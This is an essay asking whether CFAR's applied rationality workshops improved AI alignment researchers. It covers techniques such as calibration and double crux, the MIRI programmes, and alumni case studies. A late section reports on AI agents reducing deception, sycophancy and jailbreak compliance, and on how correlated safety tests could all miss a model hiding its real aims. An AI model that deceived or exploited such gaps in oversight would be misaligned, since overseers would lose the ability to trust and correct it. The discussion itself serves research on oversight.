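# Does applied rationality training make better alignment researchers?

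## What is applied rationality training, and how did alignment researchers come to receive it?

Applied rationality is a set of practical techniques meant to improve how people think and act. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, began developing and teaching them around 2012, mostly in workshops lasting a few days. Its staff took some of the material from cognitive psychology, economics and psychotherapy and worked out the rest by trial and error with participants. In *EA Global 2018 CFAR Workshop* (2018), a CFAR instructor described the two aims as getting better at forming true beliefs and letting go of false ones, and getting better at taking action that works.

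Some people who took this training worked on AI alignment or were considering it. *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, a notice for one of CFAR's courses, defines alignment as the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their users want, even when the systems are far more capable than the users across a broad range of tasks. CFAR's main partner in training these people was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit. MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, moved from trying to create friendly AI to trying to reduce the risk of unfriendly AI. For a long time it worked mainly on agent foundations, which is mathematical research on idealised agents.

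In 2017, CFAR said it had been founded both to train people in rationality and to have some of them work more effectively on the world's most important problems. In 2016 it decided to concentrate on what its alumni did about AI risk. By 2017, about one in nine of the programmes it had run had some focus on AI safety.

This training might improve alignment research in three ways. It might bring people into the field who would otherwise do something else, lead them to choose better problems once they are there, or improve their work on those problems. One effect can occur without the others, so a workshop could bring many people into the field without improving anyone's research.

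### Five techniques and one decision

Workshop participants began by treating their own lives somewhat as programmers treat software. *Building a Bugs List prompts*, from CFAR's online handbook, first instructs them to write down as many "bugs" (frustrations, frictions, problems) and "feature requests" (things that could be great) as they can. In a later prompt, they imagine a genie who will fix everything on the list and then freeze their personality for good, which tends to bring out a few more items. They then pick a bug and try one of the techniques described below on it. CFAR calls this whole activity debugging.

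Bugs range from trivial problems to a person's whole career. *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021), the reference book that CFAR gave to people who had attended its workshops, opens with a question named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories who used to ask it of his colleagues: what is the most important problem here, and what is keeping me from working on it? That question could easily lead someone who already worries about AI to work on alignment.

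Suppose a doctoral student in mathematics has been reading about AI risk for a year and cannot decide whether to leave her programme for alignment research. Her bugs list includes the decision, a half-written email to a researcher she admires, and the fact that she has been avoiding her supervisor.

**Calibration practice.** Her decision depends on guesses, such as whether anyone would hire her and whether she could come back if it went badly. She is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so that about 70% of the claims she holds at 70% confidence are true. In *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, Critch describes a computer game that he and two colleagues built in spring 2012 and that CFAR used in its workshops. The player sees a question with two possible answers (such as which of two people on a list of the world's ten richest had more money), picks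 one, and states a confidence between 50% and 99%. A right answer at confidence $p$ scores $100\log_2(2p)$ points. A wrong answer scores $100\log_2(2(1-p))$, which is negative for any confidence above 50%.

| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if right | 0 | 26 | 49 | 68 | 85 | 99 |
| Points if wrong | 0 | −32 | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
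| Average points for a player who is right 70% of the time | 0 | 9 | 12 | 8 | −10 | −100 |

The numbers look odd because of the last row. A player who is right 70% of the time does best by saying 70%, and loses heavily by claiming near-certainty. Knowing more also raises the score, so nobody can win by choosing answers with a coin toss and always saying they are 50% confident, though that would be perfectly calibrated.

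The student can do the same with her own affairs. She writes down predictions with a probability for each (80% that this lemma will work out by Friday, for example) and checks them later. If only six in ten of her 80% predictions come true, she has some reason to lower her 80% confidence that an alignment group would take her. Critch knew that going from lemmas to job prospects was a leap. He argued that the events differ but the feeling of sureness people consult is much the same each time, so practice on one kind of question might carry over "somewhat" to others. He asked social scientists to get in touch if they wanted to test this. Participants seem to have encountered calibration mostly through games of this kind, since the 2021 handbook has no class devoted to it.

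**Goal factoring.** Better odds will not settle the matter if she wants incompatible things. *Goal Factoring*, another handbook chapter, has five steps.

1. Choose an action to examine. Hers is staying in the doctorate.
2. Prepare to accept any answer, including the answer that staying is best.
3. List every goal that the action serves, the unflattering ones too. She writes down the stipend, a supervisor who reads her drafts, the title, her parents' pride. Then comes the "button test": if pressing a button would give her all of these without the doctorate, would she press it? She hesitates, which means that something is missing from the list. Perhaps she wants to prove that she finishes what she starts.
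4. Think up other ways of meeting each goal, one goal at a time, and see whether some of them combine. A leave of absence would keep the door open. A thesis chapter on an alignment problem might keep both the stipend and the supervisor.
5. Imagine actually living with the new plan, and look for the parts she would dodge.

The chapter's example is Valentine Smith, a CFAR cofounder who felt he was wasting hours on grading. He identified six goals that grading served and several drawbacks. After some failed attempts, he had his students mark their own tests in red pen, problem by problem, while he projected the solutions. CFAR rated the technique "anecdotally strong", the handbook's phrase for a method that has little or no formal research behind it but that instructors have refined using participants' feedback.

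**Trigger-action plans.** For a smaller bug like the unsent email, the student can use a simpler tool, a trigger-action plan, which ties a chosen action to an event that will happen anyway. In *Trigger-Action Planning*, CFAR teaches participants to pick a goal, find a concrete trigger, decide on an action, and rehearse the link in imagination ten times. The student might choose the feel of her laptop lid after lunch as her trigger and opening the draft as her action.

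The plan is only to open it. CFAR used to suggest bigger actions, such as taking the stairs on entering a building. When its staff followed up, they found that some participants had instead got into the habit of feeling guilty when they took the lift. So they began to recommend just looking at the stairs, which leaves the person free to choose.

Trigger-action planning is the technique with the most research behind it. It adapts psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's idea of implementation intentions, and the chapter cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Sheeran that pooled 94 studies and 8,461 participants. People who formed such plans did better than controls by an average of 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65). CFAR gave the technique the top rating, "established and confirmed". But those studies only support its use for following through on goals that people already have, such as sending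 the email once she has decided to, and a trigger-action plan can't help her make that decision.

**Focusing.** Suppose she opens the draft every day for two weeks and still does not send it. CFAR's advice is then to try a different technique, such as Focusing, rather than change the trigger, because the trouble is probably some inner conflict. Eugene Gendlin developed Focusing after studying why some psychotherapy patients make progress and others do not. He noticed that the ones who improved tended to hesitate and correct themselves, feeling their way towards a description, while the others arrived with a finished story.

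CFAR's version, in *Focusing*, is based on the claim that the mind's fast, automatic side (System 1, in Daniel Kahneman's terms) holds a great deal of accurate information that the slower, verbal side (System 2) cannot get at directly, and that some of this information surfaces as bodily sensation. So the student sits comfortably, thinks about the email and notices a tightness in her throat, the "felt sense". She tries a description, or "handle", such as "I'm worried about money", then waits, perhaps for half a minute, and checks whether the words fit the feeling. They don't, so she tries "I'm worried that he'll say no", which is closer. When she tries "I'm worried that he'll say yes, and then I'll have to tell my supervisor", the tightness eases, and she has found something to work on.

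CFAR rated Focusing "firm", one step below the top. The chapter also includes a caveat important to anyone using Focusing to make a career decision, which is that a handle that fits perfectly shows what some part of a person believes, and that belief may be false. For example, a person may believe that their supervisor minds when the supervisor doesn't.

**Double crux.** Eventually she talks to her supervisor, who thinks that leaving would be a mistake. Double crux is a method for two people who disagree and both want to find out who is right. Sabien's *Double Crux* again gives five steps: find a disagreement, make it concrete, look for a "double crux", test it, and repeat. A crux is a belief that another belief depends on. If the two of them disagree about statement A (she should leave this summer), a double crux is a statement B that they also disagree about and that could change either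 one's mind about A.

They make A concrete by naming the date and the kind of job. Each then lists what would change his or her mind. Only one item is on both lists, which is whether alignment groups readily hire people without a doctorate. She thinks they do, and he thinks they rarely do. If he is right, she will stay, and if she is right, he will drop his objection. They test B by imagining it settled each way and asking whether they would really give in, since people often discover at this point that their actual reason was a different one. Neither has conceded yet, but they now accept the same if-then statements, which Sabien already counts as winning, and they can look up the answer to the remaining question.

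In practice, people may not look it up. In a comment on the online version of the chapter, a reader complained of having practised double crux with several rationalists on a question the reader compared to judging a surgeon's technique when nobody present had medical knowledge. The reader said the group looked for cruxes among their existing beliefs and nobody opened a textbook. CFAR put double crux in its lowest category, "preliminary/tentative", and noted that it had "yet to receive formal study".

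These ratings express how sure CFAR's staff were of each technique in general use, not how much it helps anyone's research. Sabien describes a workshop as more about giving people room to reflect on how they do things, compare notes and try alternatives than about mastering an established set of techniques. That makes the training harder to evaluate, because two participants at the same workshop may have received quite different training.

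### The programmes

CFAR's general course, the mainline workshop, lasted four days and took about 23 people. Some already belonged to the rationality community or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and others came from outside both. The workshop taught only rationality, and none of the thirteen core classes in the 2021 handbook is about AI, although participants could talk about AI between classes.

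The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was much longer and much more technical. CFAR first ran it for MIRI on 7–26 July 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. It became a yearly event and got a little shorter. One edition, called the AI Summer Fellows Program, lasted 18 days and, according to *AI Summer Fellows Program*, had 20 to 24 participants. The fifth edition, by the organisers' count in *MIRI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, ran from 9 to 24 August 2019.

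The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was free and meant for mathematicians and programmers who seriously wanted to make technical progress on alignment. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) advertised an overview of the applied rationality material, a broad grounding in MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of research alongside MIRI staff. The organisers hoped to build four skills: understanding one's own mind, noticing gaps in arguments about the future of AI, knowing the field's main disagreements and open questions, and doing original research. The first two were rationality skills. The programme was also a way for MIRI to meet people, and Timelines Wiki describes the 2015 programme as "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI".

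CFAR for Machine Learning researchers took place once, in September 2016. CFAR taught most of its standard workshop and added one day of discussion about alignment at the end. MIRI did not co-organise the event. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded it, apparently through the $111,757 grant it lists under the title *Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community*. The case for the grant was that cognitive biases distort even very intelligent people's judgement about alignment.

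In *Bay Area II*, Aslanides recalls what is evidently the same event, a week in a Victorian mansion in Oakland with about 30 AI researchers and 10 staff. Attendees included people from Google Brain, MIRI and several university laboratories. All week, participants ran betting markets on their own behaviour, such as whether a randomly chosen person would do a particular thing when asked. Bettors gained points for moving the group's probability towards the truth and lost points for moving it away. Aslanides found the atmosphere "electric" and reports getting a huge amount out of the week, but the write-up does not mention the rationality techniques.

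AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) started in February 2018 and was the largest of the AI-focused programmes by volume. CFAR and MIRI ran it together about nine times a year. Later rounds had some 15 participants, which allowed more one-to-one conversation. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page lists the workshops as four days long, while an organiser who posted as colm wrote that they lasted five days and took place roughly every two months. MIRI paid for everything, including flights. It sought people from communities whose style of thinking it believed suited the problem, such as functional programmers, and also used the workshops to look for people to hire.

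Some of the workshop content loosely resembled CFAR's usual classes, and the rest covered AI forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lie, and possible paths for research. Over time the organisers increased the share of material on AI and on the biases that seem to arise when people discuss AI risk. The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, and as of 2023 MIRI had no plans for more.

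### Counterfactuals and selection

Suppose the student attends one of these workshops, leaves her doctorate, and two years later publishes good alignment research. She is grateful and says so. How much of this did the workshop cause?

The answer depends on what would have happened to her without the training. She had been reading about AI risk for a year and had half-written an email. She might have left anyway six months later, in which case the workshop only brought her move forward by six months. She might also have stayed and never thought about it again, or even found a better post than the one she took. CFAR acknowledged that some of its alumni might have done more good had they never come.

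Nobody can observe what a person would have done without the training, so we can only guess. The person's own guess may be skewed by politeness, since the agreeable answer to "did we help?" is yes. When CFAR interviewed some of its most successful alumni in 2017, it tried to get around this by asking what "counterfactual you" would be doing, a question to which the agreeable answer is that one would have done valuable things anyway.

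Another difficulty is the selection effect, a difference between trained and untrained people that comes from who attends rather than from what they are taught. Suppose, with invented figures, that twenty of every hundred people who attend an AI-focused workshop go into alignment research, against one in a hundred doctoral students in mathematics. The workshop could still have had no effect, because people who apply to spend a week on AI risk already care about it, and the organisers then interview the applicants and invite those who seem most able. CFAR similarly warned about its own survey that people who are especially excited about rationality and effective altruism may be more likely both to attend several events and to have a high impact, without one causing the other. The best remedy is to choose at random among equally promising applicants and compare those who got in with those who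 did not, since only chance then separates the two groups.

These problems affect some of the three claims about the training more than others. A career change at least has a date and a story that an interviewer can ask about. CFAR found it easier to estimate its own part in career changes than in the gains in effectiveness or skill that alumni reported. The 2016 course for machine learning researchers was meant mainly to build skill, specifically in thinking carefully about the effects of AI, and CFAR's staff wrote in 2017 that they had found it hard to tell how well the course had worked.

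## Why might training in thinking improve alignment research?

Anna Salamon, a cofounder of CFAR, gave the organisation's answer in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), which announced its turn towards AI risk. She thought "our collective epistemology", meaning how people form beliefs alone and in groups, was a bigger problem than a shortage of people who endorsed AI safety. People can adopt the opinion that AI is dangerous without any of the reasoning behind it, and Salamon doubted that spreading opinions this way would help much. CFAR would try to improve how people think, both individually and in groups, and would concentrate on the fairly small circles of people working on existential risk.

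Salamon's reason was that making a safe AI is a research problem. "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there," she wrote. If somebody already had the answer, the quickest plan would be to persuade everyone else of it, but since nobody did, CFAR would do better to help people find it. She had in mind machine learning students and researchers who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works. She described this choice as something CFAR suspected, and explained that "we believe" meant what the organisation was acting on and that individual staff might disagree.

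### Brier-boosting

Salamon's name for the plan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". Signal-boosting means getting more people to hold one's own current views. The Brier score is a measure of how accurate someone's predictions are. For each prediction, take the stated probability $p$, subtract the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over all $N$ predictions:

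$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose six of ten research ideas will turn out to work. A teacher is 90% sure of every one and boosts that signal by persuading a student to be just as sure. Each success adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each failure adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the student's score is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$. Lower scores are better, and she would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% each time, so the teacher has made her predictions worse.

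If she learns from experience that about six in ten such ideas work, and says 60% every time, she is perfectly calibrated, but her score is 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. If she can tell the ideas apart, and gives 80% to the six that work and 20% to the four that don't, her score improves to 0.04. Most of the improvement available to her comes from knowing which ideas are good. She might get that knowledge from clearer thinking or from two years of running experiments, and nobody could tell which from the score.

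Some mathematicians among the readers disliked the slogan. Jonah Sinick commented on Salamon's post that a lower Brier score is better, so nobody should want to boost it. He also complained that the Brier rule hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it one in a million, their penalties are 0.98 and 1.00. The logarithmic rule behind CFAR's calibration game would give them −564 and about −1,893 points, which better reflects how much worse the second prediction was. People who study unlikely catastrophes have some reason to care about this difference, although the case for the training doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

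An organisation with a declared cause might not be able to avoid promoting its own views, and one reader of *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* feared growing pressure to accept the community's consensus. Salamon replied to such worries nine days later in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). She promised that CFAR would give participants all the information they would want, even where staff thought some of it misleading. She also promised that it would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any persuasion and avoid any method that would work less well if participants understood it.

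### Recruiting, directing and equipping

The claims that the training recruits people, directs them to better problems and equips them to do better work lead to different predictions.

| Claim | What should change | What need not change |
|---|---|---|
| The training recruits | More people enter the field, or enter it sooner, than otherwise would | Once there, they choose the same problems as their untrained colleagues and do the work about equally well |
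| The training directs | People drop or switch projects, including people already in the field, and the new projects turn out better | On an assigned problem, trained and untrained people do equally well |
| The training equips | On an assigned problem, trained people make fewer mistakes and give up on dead ends sooner | Their jobs and research topics |

Even strong evidence of recruitment would not show that CFAR had improved anybody's thinking, because a good evening lecture on AI risk that taught no techniques might recruit as many people as a workshop. Directing is harder to establish, because a change of topic is easy to see but it may take years to find out whether the new topic was better. The cleanest test of equipping would be to give trained and untrained researchers the same problem and have judges mark the results without knowing who produced them.

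Salamon's argument is about directing and equipping supporters, since she played down the importance of their number. Her allies did not always keep to this. Under her follow-up post, a lawyer who had attended one of CFAR's first camps in 2011 complained that five years had produced some happy families, an annual party and a couple of research institutes. A supporter replied that the Future of Life Institute's leaders had attended CFAR, and that the institute had relied on volunteers inspired by CFAR to hold the conference that led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety. If that account is right, the result is impressive, but it consists of money and influential friends and doesn't show that anyone reasoned better about alignment.

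### The argument in four premises

Salamon did not set her argument out in steps, but it seems to need all of these:

1. Alignment gives researchers weak feedback, so they can be wrong for a long time without finding out.
2. Errors of reasoning, more than gaps in knowledge, hold the work back.
3. Training can remove a useful share of those errors.
4. The improvement carries over from workshop exercises to research.

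In 2016 it was easy to accept that alignment researchers got weak feedback on their work. Someone working on agent foundations can check a proof, but a valid proof may still have no bearing on an AI system that nobody has built yet. The lawyer made a similar point. Anyone can look up the global temperature or count the warheads that a disarmament group has secured, but it is harder for people to tell whether they are failing to reduce AI risk.

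Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, make this point more carefully in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Science tends to survive this kind of bad judgement because later work exposes the mistake. In alignment, people might only discover the mistake after a company has deployed a dangerous system that everyone thought was safe.

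As the lawyer noticed, weak feedback is a problem for CFAR too, because if researchers can't tell whether they are making progress, CFAR can't easily tell whether its techniques are helping them. Participants can report that they finally sent an email, but not whether their research agenda has improved.

The second premise, about errors of reasoning, has the least support. Salamon listed no alignment projects that had failed because of bad reasoning, and her readers had other explanations for slow progress. Alyssa Vance thought that people around CFAR had too few hypotheses. A friend of Vance's had once proposed founding a new country by shipping nuclear power plants to Antarctica and melting the ice. Vance thought the idea was stupid, but about six months later the same friend came up with a profitable business plan. John Maxwell added that people who aim too directly at truth may become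 less inventive, since most new ideas are foolish and embarrassing to say aloud. If the field lacks good ideas, better calibration might only help people reject bad ones.

The comments on Salamon's follow-up included a better case for the premise than the one she made. A sceptic asked whether people who knew enough about AI to affect its safety were likely to be badly lacking in rationality. Someone answered that learning about AI takes intelligence and curiosity, but that plenty of intelligent people almost never examine their own thinking. Another commenter then retold a story from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

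Kahneman put together a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. A year in, he asked everyone to estimate how much longer they would need to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from about one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert realised that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team talked about this for a few minutes, carried on as before, and finished eight years later.

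This team had the knowledge it needed, but nobody used it when making the estimates, and then nobody acted on it. One story about a schedule can't show that the same mistake holds back alignment research, but it does show that experts can make it.

It also counts against the third premise, that training can remove such errors. Kahneman had helped discover the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, yet he fell for it among people who were writing a course on judgement. One commenter concluded that teachers of rationality may fail to improve anyone's rationality. Another fairly replied that knowing about a bias could make a person less prone to it without making them immune. Only experiments can settle this, and the studies behind trigger-action plans did not test it.

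The main objection is to the argument's final premise, that the improvement carries over to research. Expertise seems to be mostly specific to a field. The sceptic in the same discussion claimed that knowledge of a subject matters far more than raw intelligence or general thinking skills, and suggested pairing AI experts with experts in the relevant parts of philosophy, much as medical ethics pairs doctors with philosophers.

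Training in thinking might improve alignment research by teaching researchers to ask what else could explain a result. Suppose a researcher trains a language model to stop flattering its users, and its flattery score falls. A careful outsider will know to ask what else could explain the fall, but won't be able to answer. An experienced researcher will know that the model may have become evasive, or may have learned the format of the test questions, and will know how to check for each.

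CFAR's defenders can reply that general habits help people use the knowledge they already have. Kahneman did not need to know anything about curricula to ask how long other teams had taken, but without that question the expert would not have brought the answer into the discussion. On this view the training should help most where field knowledge is greatest, which fits Salamon's interest in machine learning researchers but is less encouraging for newcomers. The reply is also more convincing for directing than for equipping. Whether to leave a doctorate, or to give up on a research agenda after a fruitless year, is partly a question about oneself and one's plans, which field knowledge cannot fully answer. Studies outside alignment can partly show how much training of this kind carries over to new problems.

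Training could be worthwhile even if its effects are small, though. Suppose a researcher loses 100 working days a year to projects that come to nothing. Reasoning errors cause half of that loss, training removes a tenth of the errors, and half of that improvement carries over from the workshop to her research. She saves $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ days a year, so she would recover the time spent on a four-day workshop in less than two years. All of these numbers are invented, and if any of them is zero, so is the benefit. But a gain of this size would be worth having, and nobody could detect it in a class of 23 people, because their research would differ by far more than that.

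### When AI agents run the experiments

Salamon wrote before researchers had capable language models to experiment on. Researchers can now test many alignment ideas within hours, and AI agents do a growing share of the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that needs very little human help to reduce failures such as political bias in language models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

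Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make the most detailed comparison between agents and people in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

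The score depended on how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance a method closed. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero unless it improved the model on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

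On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on an audit of the same ten failures to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

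For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair to the humans, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the humans never got to see a result and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the outcome as evidence for a division of labour in which agents search for methods and humans refine them.

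But the unfairness is informative, because the humans had to judge without feedback, which is the situation Salamon's argument is about. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The scoring was harsh, but the humans had written papers on these failures, and their field knowledge did not make up for the missing feedback. Nobody compared people with and without rationality training, so better reasoners might have made better guesses.

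These results may mean that alignment now has less need of such training. A researcher who gets a score within hours doesn't need unusual self-discipline to drop a bad idea. Agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150, so agents can be wrong most of the time and still be worth running. Human guidance on methods did not help either. Chen and colleagues started 30 fresh runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents picked their own direction. Wen and colleagues also identify a different bottleneck from Salamon's, saying that the field has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. If they are right, alignment mostly lacks hours of work, and agents can supply many of those.

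The opposite reading is that human judgement now matters more, because people had done the difficult part before the agents started, by noticing each failure and building ways to measure it. An agent has nothing to work with if nobody has noticed the failure yet. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so it mattered that a person had chosen a varied set. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, though the Anthropic blog version has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

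Originality is less likely to give humans an advantage over the agents than Vance's comment might suggest. The agents were conventional, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. But when Chen and colleagues had a language model rate novelty, it rated the human ideas slightly lower than the agents' winning methods on both failures they compared.

Bowkis and colleagues call a research task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. In the early stages of automation, they expect humans to keep most of the fuzzy tasks that the conclusions depend on, such as judging whether a result will hold outside the experiment, or whether a method has improved the metric without improving the behaviour. They also think human judgement is systematically flawed on some tasks, including steering a whole body of research.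 Training would have to correct those flaws for people to direct research well.

Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a model that is hiding its real aims. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If they all fail together because they share a mistaken assumption, the chance is one in ten. The test results look identical in both cases, so somebody has to judge how closely the tests are related. Bowkis and colleagues expect this judgment to get harder as agents produce more of the evidence, because agents built on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes and training them to satisfy human reviewers leaves behind the errors that reviewers are worst at catching.

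The first reading looks right for experimental work on failures that people can already measure, and it weakens the claim that training usefully equips researchers. The second looks right for choosing problems and interpreting results, where the claim that training directs people matters more than it did in 2016. Still, workshops are not necessarily the way to improve researchers' judgement. Bowkis and colleagues want to improve the training and oversight of the agents, and they expect agents to eventually take over many of the fuzzy tasks. Calibration practice also requires repeated feedback on whether one was right. A researcher who is 95% sure that a new system is safe to deploy gets feedback only once, possibly too late to learn from it.

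## What do individual researchers say it did for them?

In January 2017, soon after Salamon announced the turn towards AI risk, CFAR (2017) published *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*. CFAR described how thirteen alumni had come to their current work and what they guessed they would have done otherwise. Six did technical alignment research, five with MIRI and one at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The other seven were building a discussion website or working in and around effective altruism.

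CFAR chose which alumni to include and wrote the accounts, though it quoted some of the alumni at length. It wanted people whose work mattered to existential risk, so it didn't consider anyone who attended a workshop and went back to the same job.

### Five researchers at MIRI

Benya Fallenstein's case resembles that of the imaginary doctoral student with the half-written email. She had collaborated with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time. But leaving her doctorate felt untenable, and she found it hard to say why. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member, using goal factoring among other techniques. She worked out what felt so bad about leaving, saw that she could fix it, and planned a move to MIRI that met her needs.

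Fallenstein became MIRI's first major research hire after it narrowed its mission to technical work, and she went on to lead its research on agent foundations. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time of the case studies, gave her most of the credit for MIRI's research culture and for his being there. MIRI hired him in 2014 because she had asked about him, and he thought it would otherwise have taken him at least a couple more years to get involved. He also thought MIRI was so short of talent between 2013 and 2016 that if any one researcher had not joined, it would most likely have had a smaller team instead of finding a replacement.

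If all this is right, a single conversation about one person's reluctance brought MIRI a lead researcher and, indirectly, its director. But CFAR doesn't estimate how likely Fallenstein was to stay in her doctorate without the workshop, and MIRI was already interested in hiring her.

Jessica Taylor belonged to the Bay Area rationality community and expected to do machine learning research at Google, which she hoped would have some effect on AI safety. At a workshop in January 2015, she spent much of her time thinking about her career, through goal factoring and conversations with participants and staff, and decided to work at MIRI instead. She joined that August and led its second research agenda, on machine learning. Soares guessed that MIRI would not have had this agenda without her. Taylor thought she would probably have joined later anyway, and put the chance that she would never have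 joined at between 10% and 50%.

Scott Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a mathematics graduate student before he attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program in 2015. He had a year of his doctorate left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. People at the programme got him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an odd time, so he finished his doctorate in five months and joined in December. He guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc.

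Half a year of Garrabrant's time was valuable to MIRI. He was mainly responsible for logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Soares considered it MIRI's most important result of the previous five years. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, someone who had helped draft MIRI's research agenda counted it as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the big open problems.

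Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic at Berkeley, attended the same summer programme. He was already interested in AI safety but had assumed he would need several more years of education before he could contribute. The programme convinced him that he didn't need anyone's permission to start, and he later helped with Garrabrant's research.

Patrick LaVictoire was choosing between academia and a job as a data scientist when he attended a workshop in 2012. Goal factoring and Internal Family Systems, a kind of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts, helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley. The workshop also strengthened his existing friendships with people around MIRI. He began attending MIRI's own workshops, co-wrote a paper, and joined the staff in 2015. He later estimated that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about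 30% to about 60%.

### A group house in Boston

Victoria Krakovna, the researcher at DeepMind, started furthest from the field. Before 2011 she had not given AI safety much thought and knew the rationality community mainly from reading online. In the summer of 2011 she attended a workshop run by the group that became CFAR, where she met some people from Boston. She moved to Boston that autumn to begin a doctorate and soon became heavily involved in the local rationality community, whose members persuaded her to take AI risk more seriously. In 2013 she and several others started a group house called Citadel, where they practised rationality techniques, hosted visitors and discussed the world's most important problems.

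Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, were among that autumn's visitors. Both had attended a CFAR workshop in March, as had Meia Chita-Tegmark. These three and another physicist, Anthony Aguirre, already wanted to do more about existential risk. In March 2014 the four of them and Krakovna founded the Future of Life Institute.

Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who did much of the early work. Some came from the Boston rationality community and others from universities and effective altruism groups. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought leading AI researchers together with people working on AI safety. The conference led to Musk's $10 million, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, added $1.2 million. It also led to an open letter on research priorities that more than 8,000 people had signed by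 2017.

Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". Jim Babcock, another of the Boston rationalists, guessed that without CFAR there would have been no Citadel in 2013 and the community would have been much less able to support the new institute. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community, the institute probably would not have existed in the same form and the conference might not have happened. She thought some founders would most likely have pursued a similar project anyway. Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had already worked together on a conference in 2011.

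This may be the most consequential story in the case studies, and it's almost entirely about who met whom. CFAR doesn't connect any particular technique to the founding.

### Mostly recruitment

The benefits that the six alignment researchers reported fall under the three claims as follows.

| Researcher | Recruits | Directs | Equips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein | Left her doctorate for MIRI | – | – |
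| Taylor | Joined MIRI sooner, and might otherwise never have joined | Chose MIRI's research over machine learning at Google | 15–20% more productive |
| Garrabrant | Joined about half a year sooner | – | Reflects more on how he works, found new collaborators, reframed a research question |
| LaVictoire | Chance of working at MIRI rose from 30% to 60% | – | – |
| Benson-Tilsen | Started years before he had planned to | Thinks better about the big picture of research | Uses several techniques and looks for ways to improve his research |
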